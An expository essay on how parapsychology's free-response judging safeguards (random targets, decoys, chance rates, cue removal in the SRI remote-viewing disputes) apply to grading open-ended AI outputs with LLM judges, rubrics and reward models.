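# Judging Free-Text Responses: Parapsychology's Protocols and the Grading of Open-Ended AI Outputs

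## Free-response tests and the grading of open-ended model outputs

In a free-response test, participants answer in open text or a drawing instead of choosing from a list of options. Parapsychologists, who test claims of telepathy and other psychic perception, have used such tests since the 1960s. A participant describes a picture, film clip or place that she cannot see, and someone then has to decide whether the description fits. People who evaluate AI systems face much the same problem when a model writes a research report or explains its own behaviour. No program can check such text against an answer key, so a reader has to grade it. That reader is now usually another language model, called an LLM (large language model) judge. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe this in *Autorubric* as the default way to evaluate generated text at scale.

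Parapsychologists and their critics have argued for about fifty years over how judging free-text responses goes wrong, and they have developed a set of safeguards. We found no study that applies the whole protocol to grading AI outputs, so the comparison has to rest on studies that each test one part of it. In Psi Encyclopedia's *Free-Response Methods*, James Kennedy cites a 2025 study that already used AI in judging psychic trials, and he expects its role to grow.

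### A ganzfeld session

Early tests for extrasensory perception used card guessing. In the 1930s, J. B. Rhine at Duke University had people repeatedly guess which of five known symbols was on a hidden card. By the 1960s, a number of parapsychologists thought this had little in common with the experiences people report in ordinary life, and they turned to free description. This change led to the ganzfeld (German for "total field") procedure. *Does Psi Exist?* (Bem and Honorton, 1994) describes the automated version outlined below, which Charles Honorton's laboratory in Princeton ran from 1983 to 1989.

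A sender and a receiver are in separate soundproof rooms. The receiver sits in a reclining chair with halves of ping-pong balls taped over her eyes, a red light shining on them and white noise in her headphones. This dull, uniform sensation is meant to make a faint psychic signal, if there is one, easier to notice. After 14 minutes of relaxation, she spends half an hour saying aloud whatever comes into her mind.

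Meanwhile, a computer has picked the target, the item her words are supposed to describe, at random from 80 still pictures and 80 film clips of about a minute each. It plays the target repeatedly to the sender, the only person who knows what it is. The experimenter can talk with the receiver but cannot see or hear into the sender's room.

The laboratory grouped the 160 items into sets of four, chosen to be unlike one another. When the half hour is over, the computer shows the receiver the four items from the target's set in random order. This judging set consists of the target and three decoys, and the computer was equally likely to have chosen any of the four as the target. The receiver rates each item on a 40-point scale for how closely it resembles what she said. If she rates the target highest, the session counts as a direct hit. The sender comes in and reveals the target only after she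 has finished rating.

One of the sets held a tidal wave from the film *Clash of the Titans*, a speeded-up sex scene from *A Clockwork Orange*, crawling snakes from a documentary and a scene from a Bugs Bunny cartoon. A receiver who said she felt "a lot of movement, something frantic" might well call the tidal wave a match if she saw only that clip. When she sees all four, she can tell that the phrase fits most of them. She still has to choose one, and if her half hour of talk contained no information about the target, she will be right 25% of the time, which is the chance rate.

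Someone other than the receiver can do the judging. In dream-telepathy experiments at Maimonides Medical Center in New York, which came before the ganzfeld experiments, outside judges compared dream transcripts with several pictures without knowing which was the target. But Kennedy notes that participants presumably understand their own impressions best. He adds that nobody who knows the target should be in the room during judging, whoever the judge is.

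### A remote-viewing trial

Remote viewing uses a real place as the target instead of a picture. The physicists Harold Puthoff and Russell Targ developed the procedure at the Stanford Research Institute in California and described it in *A Perceptual Channel for Information Transfer over Kilometer Distances* (1976). A division director with no other role in the experiment listed more than 100 places within half an hour's drive and kept their names on cards in sealed envelopes in an office safe. For each trial, he issued one card, chosen by random number, to a group of two to four experimenters, who then drove to the place.

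The participant stayed behind with another experimenter, who knew neither the target nor the list and so could ask questions without giving clues. Half an hour after the team left, the participant began describing the place into a tape recorder and drawing it. When the team came back, they took the participant to the site to see how well the description matched it.

The descriptions were often suggestive but seldom definite. Hella Hammid, a photographer, spoke of "a kind of trough up in the air" when the target was a pedestrian overpass. Pat Price, a former police commissioner, described two pools of water in a park, one round and one rectangular, with roughly the right dimensions. The target was a public swimming pool, but he took it for a water filtration plant.

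After nine trials, a research analyst from outside the project received the nine typed transcripts, unlabelled and shuffled. He visited each of the nine places and ranked all nine transcripts there from best match to worst. A ganzfeld judge compares one description with four possible targets, whereas this judge compared nine descriptions with one target at a time, so the other descriptions served as decoys. The score was the sum of the ranks given to the correct transcripts, so perfect judging would score 9 and random ranking about 45. Price's series scored 16, with seven of the nine transcripts ranked first at their own sites. The psychologist David Marks, in *Remote Viewing Revisited* (1982), later attributed such scores to stray clues in the transcripts.

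Even with those clues, the work was not easy. Puthoff and Targ report that transcripts often seemed to match more than one target. For example, the words "looking out over a long distance" fitted a radio telescope on a hill, the observation deck of a tower and a jetty on the bay.

Researchers still disagree about whether any of this is evidence of psychic perception. Bem and Honorton reported direct hits in 32% of 329 automated ganzfeld sessions, where chance predicts 25%, and thought the result deserved psychologists' attention. A committee of the US National Research Council had concluded in 1988 that 130 years of research gave no scientific justification for believing in such phenomena. The protocols are useful to someone designing an evaluation in either case. If the effect is real, it is small, and strict judging was needed to separate it from wishful reading. If there is no effect,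 the scores above chance came from flaws in the method, selective reporting or luck, and decades of parapsychology show how high a careful-looking procedure can score when the responses contain no information about the target.

### One model answer, graded three ways

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested language models as judges and published the instructions they used. One of their sample questions was about business etiquette in Japan. Answer A recommends returning a bow, giving and receiving business cards with both hands, arriving early, dressing conservatively, learning a few phrases of Japanese, bringing a small gift and letting the host begin eating first.

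The simplest way to grade an open-ended answer is with a single score. The judge sees the question and the answer, and is instructed to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, write a short explanation, and then give a rating from 1 to 10. It has no second answer for comparison and no list of what a good answer would contain. This format is still current, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a template for scoring answers from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

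A judge can also compare two answers and either name the better one or declare a tie. Answer B makes many of the same points as answer A, but leaves out dress and language and adds that people should use titles and avoid direct eye contact. When Zheng and colleagues put A first, OpenAI's GPT-4 chose A as the more detailed, citing dress code and language. When they put B first, it chose B as the more detailed, citing titles and eye contact. Both explanations were plausible. To correct for the effect of order, the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won twice. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) still uses a close variant of their wording as a baseline.

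The third way is a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for grading AI systems that write research reports. It has 101 prompts, each with its own 20 to 43 criteria, all written by human experts. Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5. Weights of 4 or 5 mark what an adequate answer must contain, and negative weights penalize errors and irrelevant material.

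A miniature rubric for the Japan question might look like this. The criteria and weights are invented, but the answers are the real ones.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that people bow in greeting | 5 | met | met |
| Says to handle business cards with both hands | 4 | met | unclear |
| Mentions hierarchy or the use of titles | 3 | not met | met |
| Recommends an expensive gift | −4 | not met | not met |

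Rao and Callison-Burch use the common scoring rule, which adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets, divides by the total of the positive weights, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Answer A gets 9 out of 12, or 0.75. Answer B tells the reader to handle the card "with respect" but does not mention hands, so its score depends on how the judge reads that phrase. A strict judge gives B 8 out of 12, or 0.67, and ranks it below A, while a generous judge decides that respect implies both hands, gives B full marks, and ranks it above A.

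Designers of rubric judges know about this and try to prevent it with instructions. The prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the judge one criterion at a time and tells it to count partial satisfaction as zero and never to compare the response with another one. Banning comparison is a sensible way to keep the criteria separate, but it removes what a ganzfeld judge relies on.

### When the reader knows the answer

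The generous judge of answer B knew what the text was supposed to say and read that meaning into it. The same thing happens with "a kind of trough up in the air". Before anyone names the target, the phrase could refer to a gutter, an aqueduct or a ski jump. Once the reader is standing under a pedestrian overpass, it sounds like an exact description, because the reader interprets the words to fit the overpass.

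Even Marks, a critic of remote viewing, found the experience "compelling and direct and, on occasion, eerie" when he tried it himself, going to the site straight after the description and looking for correspondences. But when he and his colleague Richard Kammann ran their own tests, none of their judges could accurately match the transcripts to the places. So a reader who knows the target can feel a very strong match with the sort of text that is of little use to a reader who doesn't.

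AI evaluators often show their judges the correct answer. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), a panel of LLM judges scores free-text descriptions of short clips, written by models that process images as well as text. Each judge sees the clip's correct category while scoring. The researchers adopted this practice from an earlier study with human raters. A rater can hardly score accuracy without knowing what the clip shows, but the resulting score doesn't measure how well the same description would have fitted a clip from another category. The judges' prompt also included the average score that human participants had earned on each clip. No human rater had been given that figure, and the researchers concluded in their own audit that it raised the scores.

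Knowing the correct answer can help a judge. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as right. It did so in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary instructions and in 3 of 20 when it also had a reference solution. If the correct total is $280, a judge cannot interpret $295 as a match. Knowing the answer is a danger when the text is vague enough to fit several things, as it is in free-response tests.

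### Matching tasks and quality tasks

The judge's task affects how much of the parapsychologists' remedy an AI evaluator can use. In a matching task, the judge decides whether a text describes one particular hidden or reference item. Every ganzfeld session is a matching task, and so is checking whether an auditor's report names the behaviour that researchers secretly trained into a model. In a quality task, such as grading the answers about Japan, the judge decides how good a response is, with no single item for it to match. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes a related distinction between open-ended comparison of preferences and scoring a student's solution against a reference answer.

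Decoys can be used in exactly the same way in matching tasks, such as judging the auditor's report. The researchers list four behaviours they could train into the model, draw one at random and train it in. Later they give the judge the report and all four behaviours, without saying which is real. A vague report ("the model is sometimes too agreeable") succeeds only if it fits the real behaviour better than the other three. A judge's leniency doesn't distort the result, because it benefits all four behaviours equally. Because the draw was random, a judge given a report with no information in it has a one-in-four chance of picking the right behaviour, however fluent the report is and whatever the judge's habits are.

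In quality tasks, no hidden target has been drawn, so there is no set of items that could have been drawn instead and no chance rate to beat. Comparing two answers only superficially resembles judging a target against one decoy. A decoy is wrong by construction, but answer B may be as good as answer A, or both may be poor. A judge that flips a coin will prefer A half the time, regardless of A's quality.

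Researchers can still give the judge a right answer to find by planting alternatives that they know to be worse. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) does this with AI research agents. The judge compares a verified run with alternatives that contain failures, and it should prefer the verified one. This is a good test of the judge, but it does not establish how good the next unverified report is.

Graders can also use a mismatched control, in which they score a response against the rubric for a different question. If the answer about Japan also does well on a rubric for business etiquette in Korea, some of its marks came from advice that would suit almost any country. The control is informative only if the two questions are similar, since any answer about Japan would fail a rubric for a chemistry question. Even then, the result needs interpretation in a way that a ganzfeld miss does not, because some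 advice, such as being punctual, is sound in both countries and deserves marks under either rubric.

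## Choosing decoys and finding the chance rate

Scoring the answer about Japan against a Korean rubric works only if that rubric is a well-chosen decoy. Parapsychologists have rules for choosing decoys in a free-response test, mainly to set the chance rate.

### How to build a judging set

Kennedy describes the usual procedure in Psi Encyclopedia, and it is much the same as the Princeton laboratory's. Researchers take four unlike items, draw one at random as the target, and shuffle the four before displaying them. They may choose the set for each trial by any method, as long as they draw the target from it at random.

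If all four items in a set showed beaches, a receiver who correctly described sand and surf would give the judge no way to choose between them. The receiver would score a hit one time in four, the same as one who described nothing. When the items differ, even a partial description can help the judge identify the target. Shuffling the items keeps the judge from learning that the target tends to come first. Drawing the target at random from the set matters most, because it fixes the chance rate regardless of the judge's habits.

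Suppose a response contains no information about the target. The judge will still have preferences. Perhaps people in reclining chairs often mention water, so the judge picks the tidal wave 70% of the time and each of the other three clips 10% of the time. Each clip is the target in a quarter of trials, so the expected hit rate is

¼ × 70% + ¼ × 10% + ¼ × 10% + ¼ × 10% = 25%.

Any other set of preferences gives the same answer, because the four percentages always add up to 100. A judge's bias can't raise the score of an empty response, but it makes the test less sensitive, since someone who nearly always picks the wave will miss real information about snakes.

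This arithmetic is valid only if every item in the set is equally likely to be the target, and researchers can break that condition by accident. Kennedy describes experiments that reuse one set for several trials and exclude the targets already used, so that the participant doesn't get the same one twice. With a set of four, only one item can be the target by the fourth trial, though the judge still sees all four. A participant who knows the earlier targets and avoids describing them will help the judge rule them out. Kennedy recommends using a new set for each trial, or drawing from the full set every time and accepting that a target may come up twice.

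### Decoys of a different kind

AI evaluators often have no pool of items to draw from, so they start with a real item, such as a reference answer, and write decoys to go with it. Because they don't choose the target at random, the judge's biases affect the score. Suppose a doctor wrote the reference answer and a language model wrote three decoys. A judge biased toward the doctor's style might pick the reference 60% of the time even when the response is blank. The chance rate is then 60%, and a method that scores 65% is only slightly better than chance.

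Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured an effect of this sort in reward models, which give responses numerical scores and which developers use to train other models and filter data. In one test they scored each response under its own prompt and under three related prompts that a language model had written, each asking for something else. They then replaced every response with the same stock sentence, which thanked the user and promised to help. By chance, the original prompt should then get the top score 25% of the time. It did so at roughly that rate for five of the seven models, but 43% and 47% of the time for the other two. Those two models tended to score the original prompt above the decoys even though the response gave no clue to which prompt was the original. When the decoys were instead four other prompts drawn at random from the same dataset, the original prompt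 got the top score 19 to 21% of the time, close to the chance rate of 20%.

When the decoys and the target have different origins, an evaluator can easily measure the chance rate by scoring a stock response. If it gets more hits than the theoretical rate predicts, the evaluator can write better decoys or compare results with the measured rate instead.

Decoys that are too different from the target also make a hit less informative. If the target is a waterfall and the decoys are a violin, a courtroom and a plate of pasta, a judge can pick the target from the word "outdoors" alone. The chance rate is still 25% if the draw was fair, but a hit shows only that the response conveyed the target's general category. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results, the original prompt won 69 to 79% of the time across six reward models when the decoy prompt asked for only part of what the original asked,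 and 97 to 99% of the time when the decoy came from a different domain. A match rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the decoys.

### Raw scores and margins

Suppose two methods, A and B, produce reports about hidden items. A judge sees one report and one item at a time and decides whether they match. The figures are invented.

| Method | Matches its target | Matches a decoy | Margin |
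|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| B | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

A's reports fit more than half of the items they were not about, so most of A's 70% in the first column would be expected by chance. Someone who looks only at that column will miss this and prefer A.

Take 100 reports from each method and check each one against its target and three decoys. A's reports produce 70 correct matches and 165 false ones, so a "match" verdict is right 30% of the time. Picking an item blindly would be right 25% of the time. B's reports produce 60 correct matches and 60 false ones, so a match is right half the time. If the judge has to choose one item from each set, and guesses whenever several items match or none does, A scores about 31% direct hits and B about 49%. (This assumes that the verdicts on the four items are independent.)

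A does find ten more targets in every hundred, which might count in its favour if missing a target were a disaster and false matches did no harm. But a report vague enough to match everything would do best by that standard, so the first column alone is not a good basis for judging.

The comparison is fair only if both methods use the same decoys, since close decoys would shrink either method's margin. It also needs enough trials for a significance test to rule out luck.

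### Mismatched references and rubrics

The same subtraction works when a judge grades answers against a reference or rubric. The evaluator keeps the responses and the judge's instructions unchanged, replaces each reference or rubric with the one from a neighbouring question, and counts how often the responses still pass. This pass rate corresponds to the decoy column in the table.

The judge must not know which reference is the wrong one. Some AI graders see wrong answers next to the right one, but the answers are labeled. The judge in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) receives the true answer and a list of "irrelevant answers", and it must fail any response that discusses a point from the list. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o sees one answer marked correct and one marked incorrect.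 Two of the researchers also graded 235 responses by the same criteria, and average agreement among the three graders was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the graders apply the criteria consistently, but it doesn't measure how many responses would still pass if someone switched the labels. That number is probably small for short factual answers but could be large for long, vague ones.

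Current scorers can usually match a response to its prompt when the decoys are unrelated. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response against its own prompt and four random ones. The correct prompt scored highest 86 to 99% of the time, depending on the scorer, against a chance rate of 20%. Three of the scorers were general language models acting as judges, and their rates were 86%, 94% and 96%.

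A mismatched item isn't a neutral baseline. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a small language model write eight solutions to each of many mathematics problems, and a reward model pick the best. They then repeated the selection with the problem deleted, and again with a different problem in its place.

| What the reward model saw | Share of chosen solutions that were correct |
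|---|---|
| Solutions with their own problem | 35.2% |
| Solutions with no problem | 32.2% |
| Solutions with another problem | 24.0% |
| No selection: the small model on its own | 24.8% |

Selection improved the small model's results by 10.4 points, and 7.4 of those points remained when the reward model could not see the problem. It was mostly rating whether a solution was coherent. Showing it the wrong problem eliminated the whole gain. An evaluator who ran only this mismatched control would find a margin of 11 points and conclude that the reward model relies heavily on the problem, but deleting the problem gives a margin of only 3. Both controls are worth running, because a wrong problem can mislead a scorer that would have done quite well without one. The differences were much smaller when a stronger model wrote the solutions. For one of the larger reward models, the three conditions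 gave 66.7%, 65.8% and 64.4%.

Rubrics also contain criteria that almost any response will meet. The judge's instructions in *RuACT* (2026) explain that the response "Apples are red" satisfies the criterion "Does not mention strawberries". This is correct, but nearly every response to any other question would satisfy it too. A rubric with many such criteria will give high marks to mismatched responses even if the judge makes no mistakes, so evaluators should count these criteria separately.

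### When a mismatched pass is deserved

A mismatched score on a quality task is not a chance rate in the ganzfeld sense, because an answer can deserve marks under a rubric written for a different question. Advice to be punctual, for example, deserves marks under either country's rubric. Good writing deserves them under even more rubrics, since any clear and well-organised answer meets a criterion for clarity and organisation, whatever question it was written for. Treating that pass as an error would penalise good writing.

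A full answer to a broad question will often also answer a narrower question contained in it. With Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's closest decoys, some of the higher scores for the narrower prompt may therefore have been reasonable.

One response is to separate specific criteria from general ones. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) draws a similar line in its instructions for deliberately damaging a rubric by replacing exact values and checkable conditions with words such as "clear", "appropriate" and "well-written". A criterion about handling business cards with both hands should fail under almost any mismatch. If it often passes, either the judge is too lenient or the criterion is too broad. A criterion about clarity should pass at much the same rate everywhere, and its mismatched score reflects how well the system writes. If one system leads another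 by eight points and all eight come from general criteria, it writes better, but the scores don't show that it knows more about Japan.

In practice the two groups will overlap. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) describes changing responses so that they pass or fail one criterion at a time, then checking which other verdicts change. Criteria that a response already passed were more redundant than criteria it failed. Ten passes may therefore reflect two or three strengths, so an evaluator can't count them as ten separate hits.

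The judge may also fail to score each criterion separately. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) examines 25 language models that grade essays. The researchers looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to each criterion, then tested how much strengthening it changed the scores. In the seven models that agreed best with human graders, strengthening the direction for one criterion raised the scores on other criteria almost as much as the score on that criterion, with a difference of only 0.011 points. The researchers could not determine why, because the human graders had given each essay only an overall mark. But the result suggests that a high score on a specific criterion can partly reflect general quality.

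Subtracting a baseline can also remove information that the evaluator wants. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took each response's score, subtracted the average score of other responses to the same prompt, and kept the top 30% of the whole collection. Human ratings of helpfulness were lower for these responses than for the top 30% by raw score. The loss was between 0.07 and 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4 for the six main reward models, and in the same range for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Some prompts had attracted better answers, and the subtraction hid that difference. The result doesn't carry over directly to a mismatched control, which pairs the same response with another prompt or rubric instead of using other responses to the same prompt. It is still a reason to report both the matched and mismatched scores, not only the difference between them.

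### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

The stock sentence tests a scorer on a response with no content. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion, without the response.

The researchers mainly used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria written by clinicians. Four small language models produced answers, and a fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier on the text of the criteria and the judge's verdicts, without giving it the conversations or answers.

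The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on criteria the judge passed and those it failed, so guessing gives 50%. Ordinary accuracy is less impressive, because one verdict was much more common than the other. On answers from Google's Gemma, the classifier was right 83% of the time, while always predicting the more common verdict would be right 89% of the time on the larger HealthBench set. Criteria that the judge failed tended to be longer and to use words such as "not" and "fails" more often. The researchers also found a predictive signal outside medicine, in ResearchRubrics.

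This can happen even with a good judge. Bagaria and colleagues give the example of a criterion that requires a standard second-line drug class and a specific correct initial dose. Small models will usually get that wrong and a perfect judge will fail them, so a classifier can learn that responses often fail criteria about exact doses. Bagaria and colleagues recognised that differences in difficulty could explain their result, so they ran two experiments that hold the case fixed.

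In one test, the researchers took 500 conversations and one criterion from each. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer designed to meet the criterion and one designed to violate it. The researchers inspected the pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B judged both answers. A good judge should pass the first answer and fail the second. The last column shows how a judge would do by tossing a coin for each answer.

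| Verdicts on the pair | Pairs (of 493 valid) | Share | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only the answer meant to meet the criterion | 186 | 37.7% | 25% |
| Passes only the answer meant to violate it | 88 | 17.8% | 25% |
| Passes both | 107 | 21.7% | 25% |
| Fails both | 112 | 22.7% | 25% |

The expected reversal happened in 37.7% of pairs, only slightly better than a coin would do. The judge passed 59% of the answers meant to meet the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, a margin of 20 points, so the judge looks more like method A than method B. Difficulty can't be the reason, because the judge applied the same criterion to both answers in a pair. Faulty pairs could be part of the reason, since a 7B model may well fail to write a medical answer that meets a clinician's criterion, and a manual check won't necessarily catch every failure.

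In the other experiment, the answer stayed the same and Mistral-7B reversed the criterion. Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict as expected in 16.8% of 1,000 cases with answers from Gemma and in 32.2% with answers from Llama. These figures look worse but are harder to interpret. In nearly all the remaining cases, the judge failed the answer under both versions. With Gemma's answers, it failed both 824 times and passed both only 8 times. The judge may tend to fail most answers, but the result also depends on how Mistral-7B reversed the criteria. If "gives the correct dose" became "gives an incorrect dose", the judge was right to fail an answer under both versions when it mentioned no dose. With a plain negation, like the one about strawberries, every answer should pass exactly one version. The researchers checked by hand that the meaning was reversed, but a criterion about incorrect doses could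 pass that check.

Bagaria and colleagues write that their findings are "not a model capacity limitation", but they tested only one judge, a small model. Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, give some indirect evidence about newer judges. They kept a text fixed and told the judge to give one attribute more or less weight than usual. GPT-5.6-sol scored a one-line summary of a news article 6 out of 10. The score fell to 5 when the judge was told to give more weight to coverage of the article's important content, and rose to 7 when it was told to give this less weight, as expected for a summary that omits most of the article. With another recent judge, Jev, instructions about all 14 attributes moved the scores by more than the variation between repeated runs, though stronger wording didn't always produce a larger change.

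Newer judges react to changes in what they are asked to assess, but that is easier than reversing a verdict correctly. The 37.7% figure describes only Qwen2.5-7B. A team that uses a different judge can test it by running the reversal on a few hundred of the team's own cases.

### Preferences between identical answers

A decoy can also be an exact copy of the target. If a judge compares two identical answers, the only correct verdict is a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls any other verdict "dark current", after the signal that a light sensor produces in the dark.

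One test used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that labels one answer to each question as better and others as worse. Two judges, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, compared the better answer with an exact copy of itself, once with neutral instructions and once with strict ones. Neither judge preferred a copy in any of the 102 cases under either set of instructions.

Qwen2.5-32B got a perfect score on the duplicate test with both neutral and strict instructions, but a judge that called every comparison a tie would too. Usami and colleagues therefore had the same judges compare the better answer with a worse one of similar length. Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer in 82% of comparisons with neutral instructions but 59% with strict ones, because the number of ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204. Wrong choices also fell from 35 to 16, so someone who minds a wrong choice much more than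 a tie might still prefer the strict instructions.

A judge can also choose well even if it sometimes prefers one of two identical answers. When the researchers repeated the test with other judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b made this mistake in 2 of 102 cases under neutral instructions. It picked the better answer 89% of the time, more often than either of the original judges.

A larger run used 485 new questions and another judge, Qwen3.5-35B. The judge never preferred a duplicate, and under strict instructions it chose the better answer in 80% of comparisons. But on questions about following instructions precisely, it did so in only 58 of 154 (38%). Ties count as failures here, so this isn't necessarily worse than guessing, but the lower rate on these questions can't be seen from the overall figure.

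Identical text is also unusually easy to recognise. In an earlier exploratory test, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical answers. The researchers then showed it 60 pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same requirements, presenting each pair in both orders. It named a winner every time, and in 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the same position in both orders. Real comparisons are much more like these pairs than like duplicates, so a perfect score on duplicates is weak evidence that a judge will call a tie when differently worded answers are equally good.

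It is hard to know whether two different answers are equal. Usami and colleagues could prove equality for computer code by running pairs of differently written programs on every input in a fixed range. Three judges compared 96 such pairs and called all of them ties. Two of the three, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, also chose a correct program over a faulty one at least 95% of the time. No such proof exists for two essays, so planting worse answers is more practical for prose.

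## Removing cues that give the answer away

A random draw and good decoys set the chance rate only if the judge must rely on the response alone. Transcripts, photographs and file names often contain cues as well. A cue is a detail, such as a date at the top of a page, that points to the right verdict without bearing on the judge's task. From 1978 to 1986, parapsychologists and critics argued about the cues in the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) remote-viewing trials, where a judge matched nine transcripts to the nine places that experimenters had visited.

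### Matching transcripts without reading the descriptions

*Information transmission in remote viewing experiments* (Marks and Kammann, 1978) argued that stray remarks in the transcripts could explain SRI's success with Pat Price. SRI would not release the transcripts, but its main judge, Arthur Hastings, lent Marks all nine from the Price series and showed him six of the nine from the Hella Hammid series.

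The transcripts were mostly honest description, but they also contained dates, times, mentions of earlier targets and remarks by the experimenter who sat with the participant. In Price's fourth session, Targ said "Nothing like having three successes behind you", so the transcript could not have come from the first three trials. Four of the six Hammid transcripts had dates on them.

Knowing when a session took place helps a judge only if the judge also knows the order of the targets. Hastings knew the order when he judged the Price series, because SRI had given him the list of places in the order they were visited. Puthoff denied this in a 1978 letter to Marks, then confirmed it in 1980 and called it an error.

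The Hammid series is less clear-cut. Hastings received a list of targets, a stack of pages with one place on each, and a map. Palmer (1986), in *An Evaluative Report on the Current Status of Parapsychology*, a review for the US Army, notes that Hastings, not knowing whether SRI had shuffled the list, shuffled it himself. But the order of the pages correlated at 0.83 with the order of the visits. Palmer, himself a parapsychologist, thought this less damaging than it sounds, since he could produce a correlation of 0.85 with every page in the wrong position. Even so, a judge who suspected that the order meant something could have told fairly reliably whether a visit came early or late in the series.

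Marks found 24 cues in the six Hammid transcripts. He gave three people in New Zealand the cues, the target lists and the map, but none of Hammid's descriptions. They were 12,000 km from the sites and could not visit them. One of the three explained the reasoning:

1. Targ was the traveller for transcripts 3 and 8, both on September 18. Puthoff was the traveller for the other four.
2. Transcripts 6 and 9 came from consecutive visits on the morning of October 11, which left 2 and 7 as the last pair.
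3. Transcript 7 mentioned a "pumpkin field" that Hammid had already seen, so the pumpkin patch belonged with 6 and 9. The railroad bridge was close to it on the map and probably belonged there too.
4. That left the overpass and the parking garage for 2 and 7.
5. In transcript 3, Hammid complained that Targ had said "I'll see you in church" as he left. The judge therefore assigned it to the church, and transcript 8 to the merry-go-round.

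The last step was wrong, because Targ had gone to the merry-go-round. The judge swapped those two but got the other four right, with some luck in ordering each pair. The three judges' rank sums were 10, 8 and 8, where a perfect score is 6 and random ranking would average 21. Hastings, who had the full transcripts and visited the sites, scored 9 on the same six. The comparison slightly favours the New Zealand judges, because they had six transcripts to sort and Hastings had nine.

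In the third step, the judge assumed that places close together on the map were targets on the same day. Palmer found this odd, because if SRI drew each target at random, as described in its published procedure, distance should not have predicted which targets shared a day. Either the judge was lucky or SRI did not follow the procedure.

Marks and Kammann also tested the cues alone on the Price series. They gave eight judges the targets in their true order and, from each transcript, only the revealing remarks. All eight matched the remarks to the targets far better than chance.

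These results show that the cues were enough to produce SRI's scores, but not that Hastings used them, since he also had the descriptions. Finding out what the descriptions contributed requires removing the cues and judging again, which both sides did with the Price series.

### Two attempts to judge the Price series again

Marks and Kammann gave edited transcripts to two research psychologists, who visited the sites and tried to match each transcript to its site. The psychologists did about as well as chance. Marks and Kammann used only five of the nine transcripts because SRI had published material from the other four, which the psychologists might have seen.

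Charles Tart, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, edited all nine transcripts. His account appears in *Information Transmission in Remote Viewing Experiments* (Puthoff and Targ, 1979), a draft of the reply that the three men published in *Nature* in 1980. Tart first tested two possible judges on five transcripts from another SRI series and chose the one who matched all five correctly. The other matched only one.

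Tart then deleted every remark in the Price transcripts that might indicate the order of the sessions or refer to another session. He shuffled the transcripts and the list of places separately. The judge visited each place and rated all nine transcripts there from 0 to 100. At seven of the nine places, the correct transcript got the highest rating. Someone who paired transcripts and places at random would get exactly seven right about once in 10,000 attempts.

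The ratings were also unusually decisive. Most were zero, and four correct transcripts got 100. Puthoff and Targ argued that this was no surprise given what Price had said. He described a marina as "a little boat jetty or boat dock along the bay", and for Hoover Tower he said it seemed like Hoover Tower. A judge could match these descriptions to their sites without any dates. They could be the result of a leak to Price, luck or psychic perception, but changing how judges work can't show which.

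Marks objected that Tart knew the correct matches while editing, so Tart might unintentionally have been more willing to cut a remark that didn't fit the target than one that did. Marks also doubted that anyone could show the new judge knew nothing about the published trials. Puthoff and Targ responded with a second reanalysis that adjusted the odds on each trial for the cues. The result was still significant, but Palmer could not find the details of the reanalysis.

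Palmer took these objections seriously but thought Marks and Kammann's rejudging had worse problems. Dropping four transcripts made a real effect harder to detect, especially since SRI had tended to publish its best matches. Sceptics had chosen the judges, who may not have tried hard. Nobody reported who edited the transcripts, so the objection to Tart might apply here too.

Critics finally obtained the transcripts in July 1985. The next year, Marks and Christopher Scott reported in *Nature* that Tart had left cues in them, and concluded that the SRI experiments had not demonstrated remote viewing. This seriously undermines the rejudging, because its purpose was to remove the cues. As with Hastings, though, finding a cue doesn't prove that the judge relied on it.

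Marks and Kammann established that the original judging of the Price series was invalid, and Palmer agreed. Tart established that a judge could still make seven matches after a knowledgeable person had tried to remove the cues. Neither side settled how many matches a judge would make if all the cues were removed. Palmer proposed a test that could have settled this. An impartial editor who did not know the matches would prepare every transcript, someone would shuffle all the materials, and several motivated judges would rate them without knowing what experiment they came from. When Palmer wrote, nobody had rejudged the Hammid series.

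### A cue that no editor can delete

SRI's trials had the same weakness as experiments that reuse a judging set. Participants saw each target after describing it, so they could help the judge by avoiding it in later descriptions. The psychologist Ray Hyman and James Kennedy independently pointed this out in 1979, according to *Paranormal Phenomena*, a chapter in a National Research Council committee's 1988 report.

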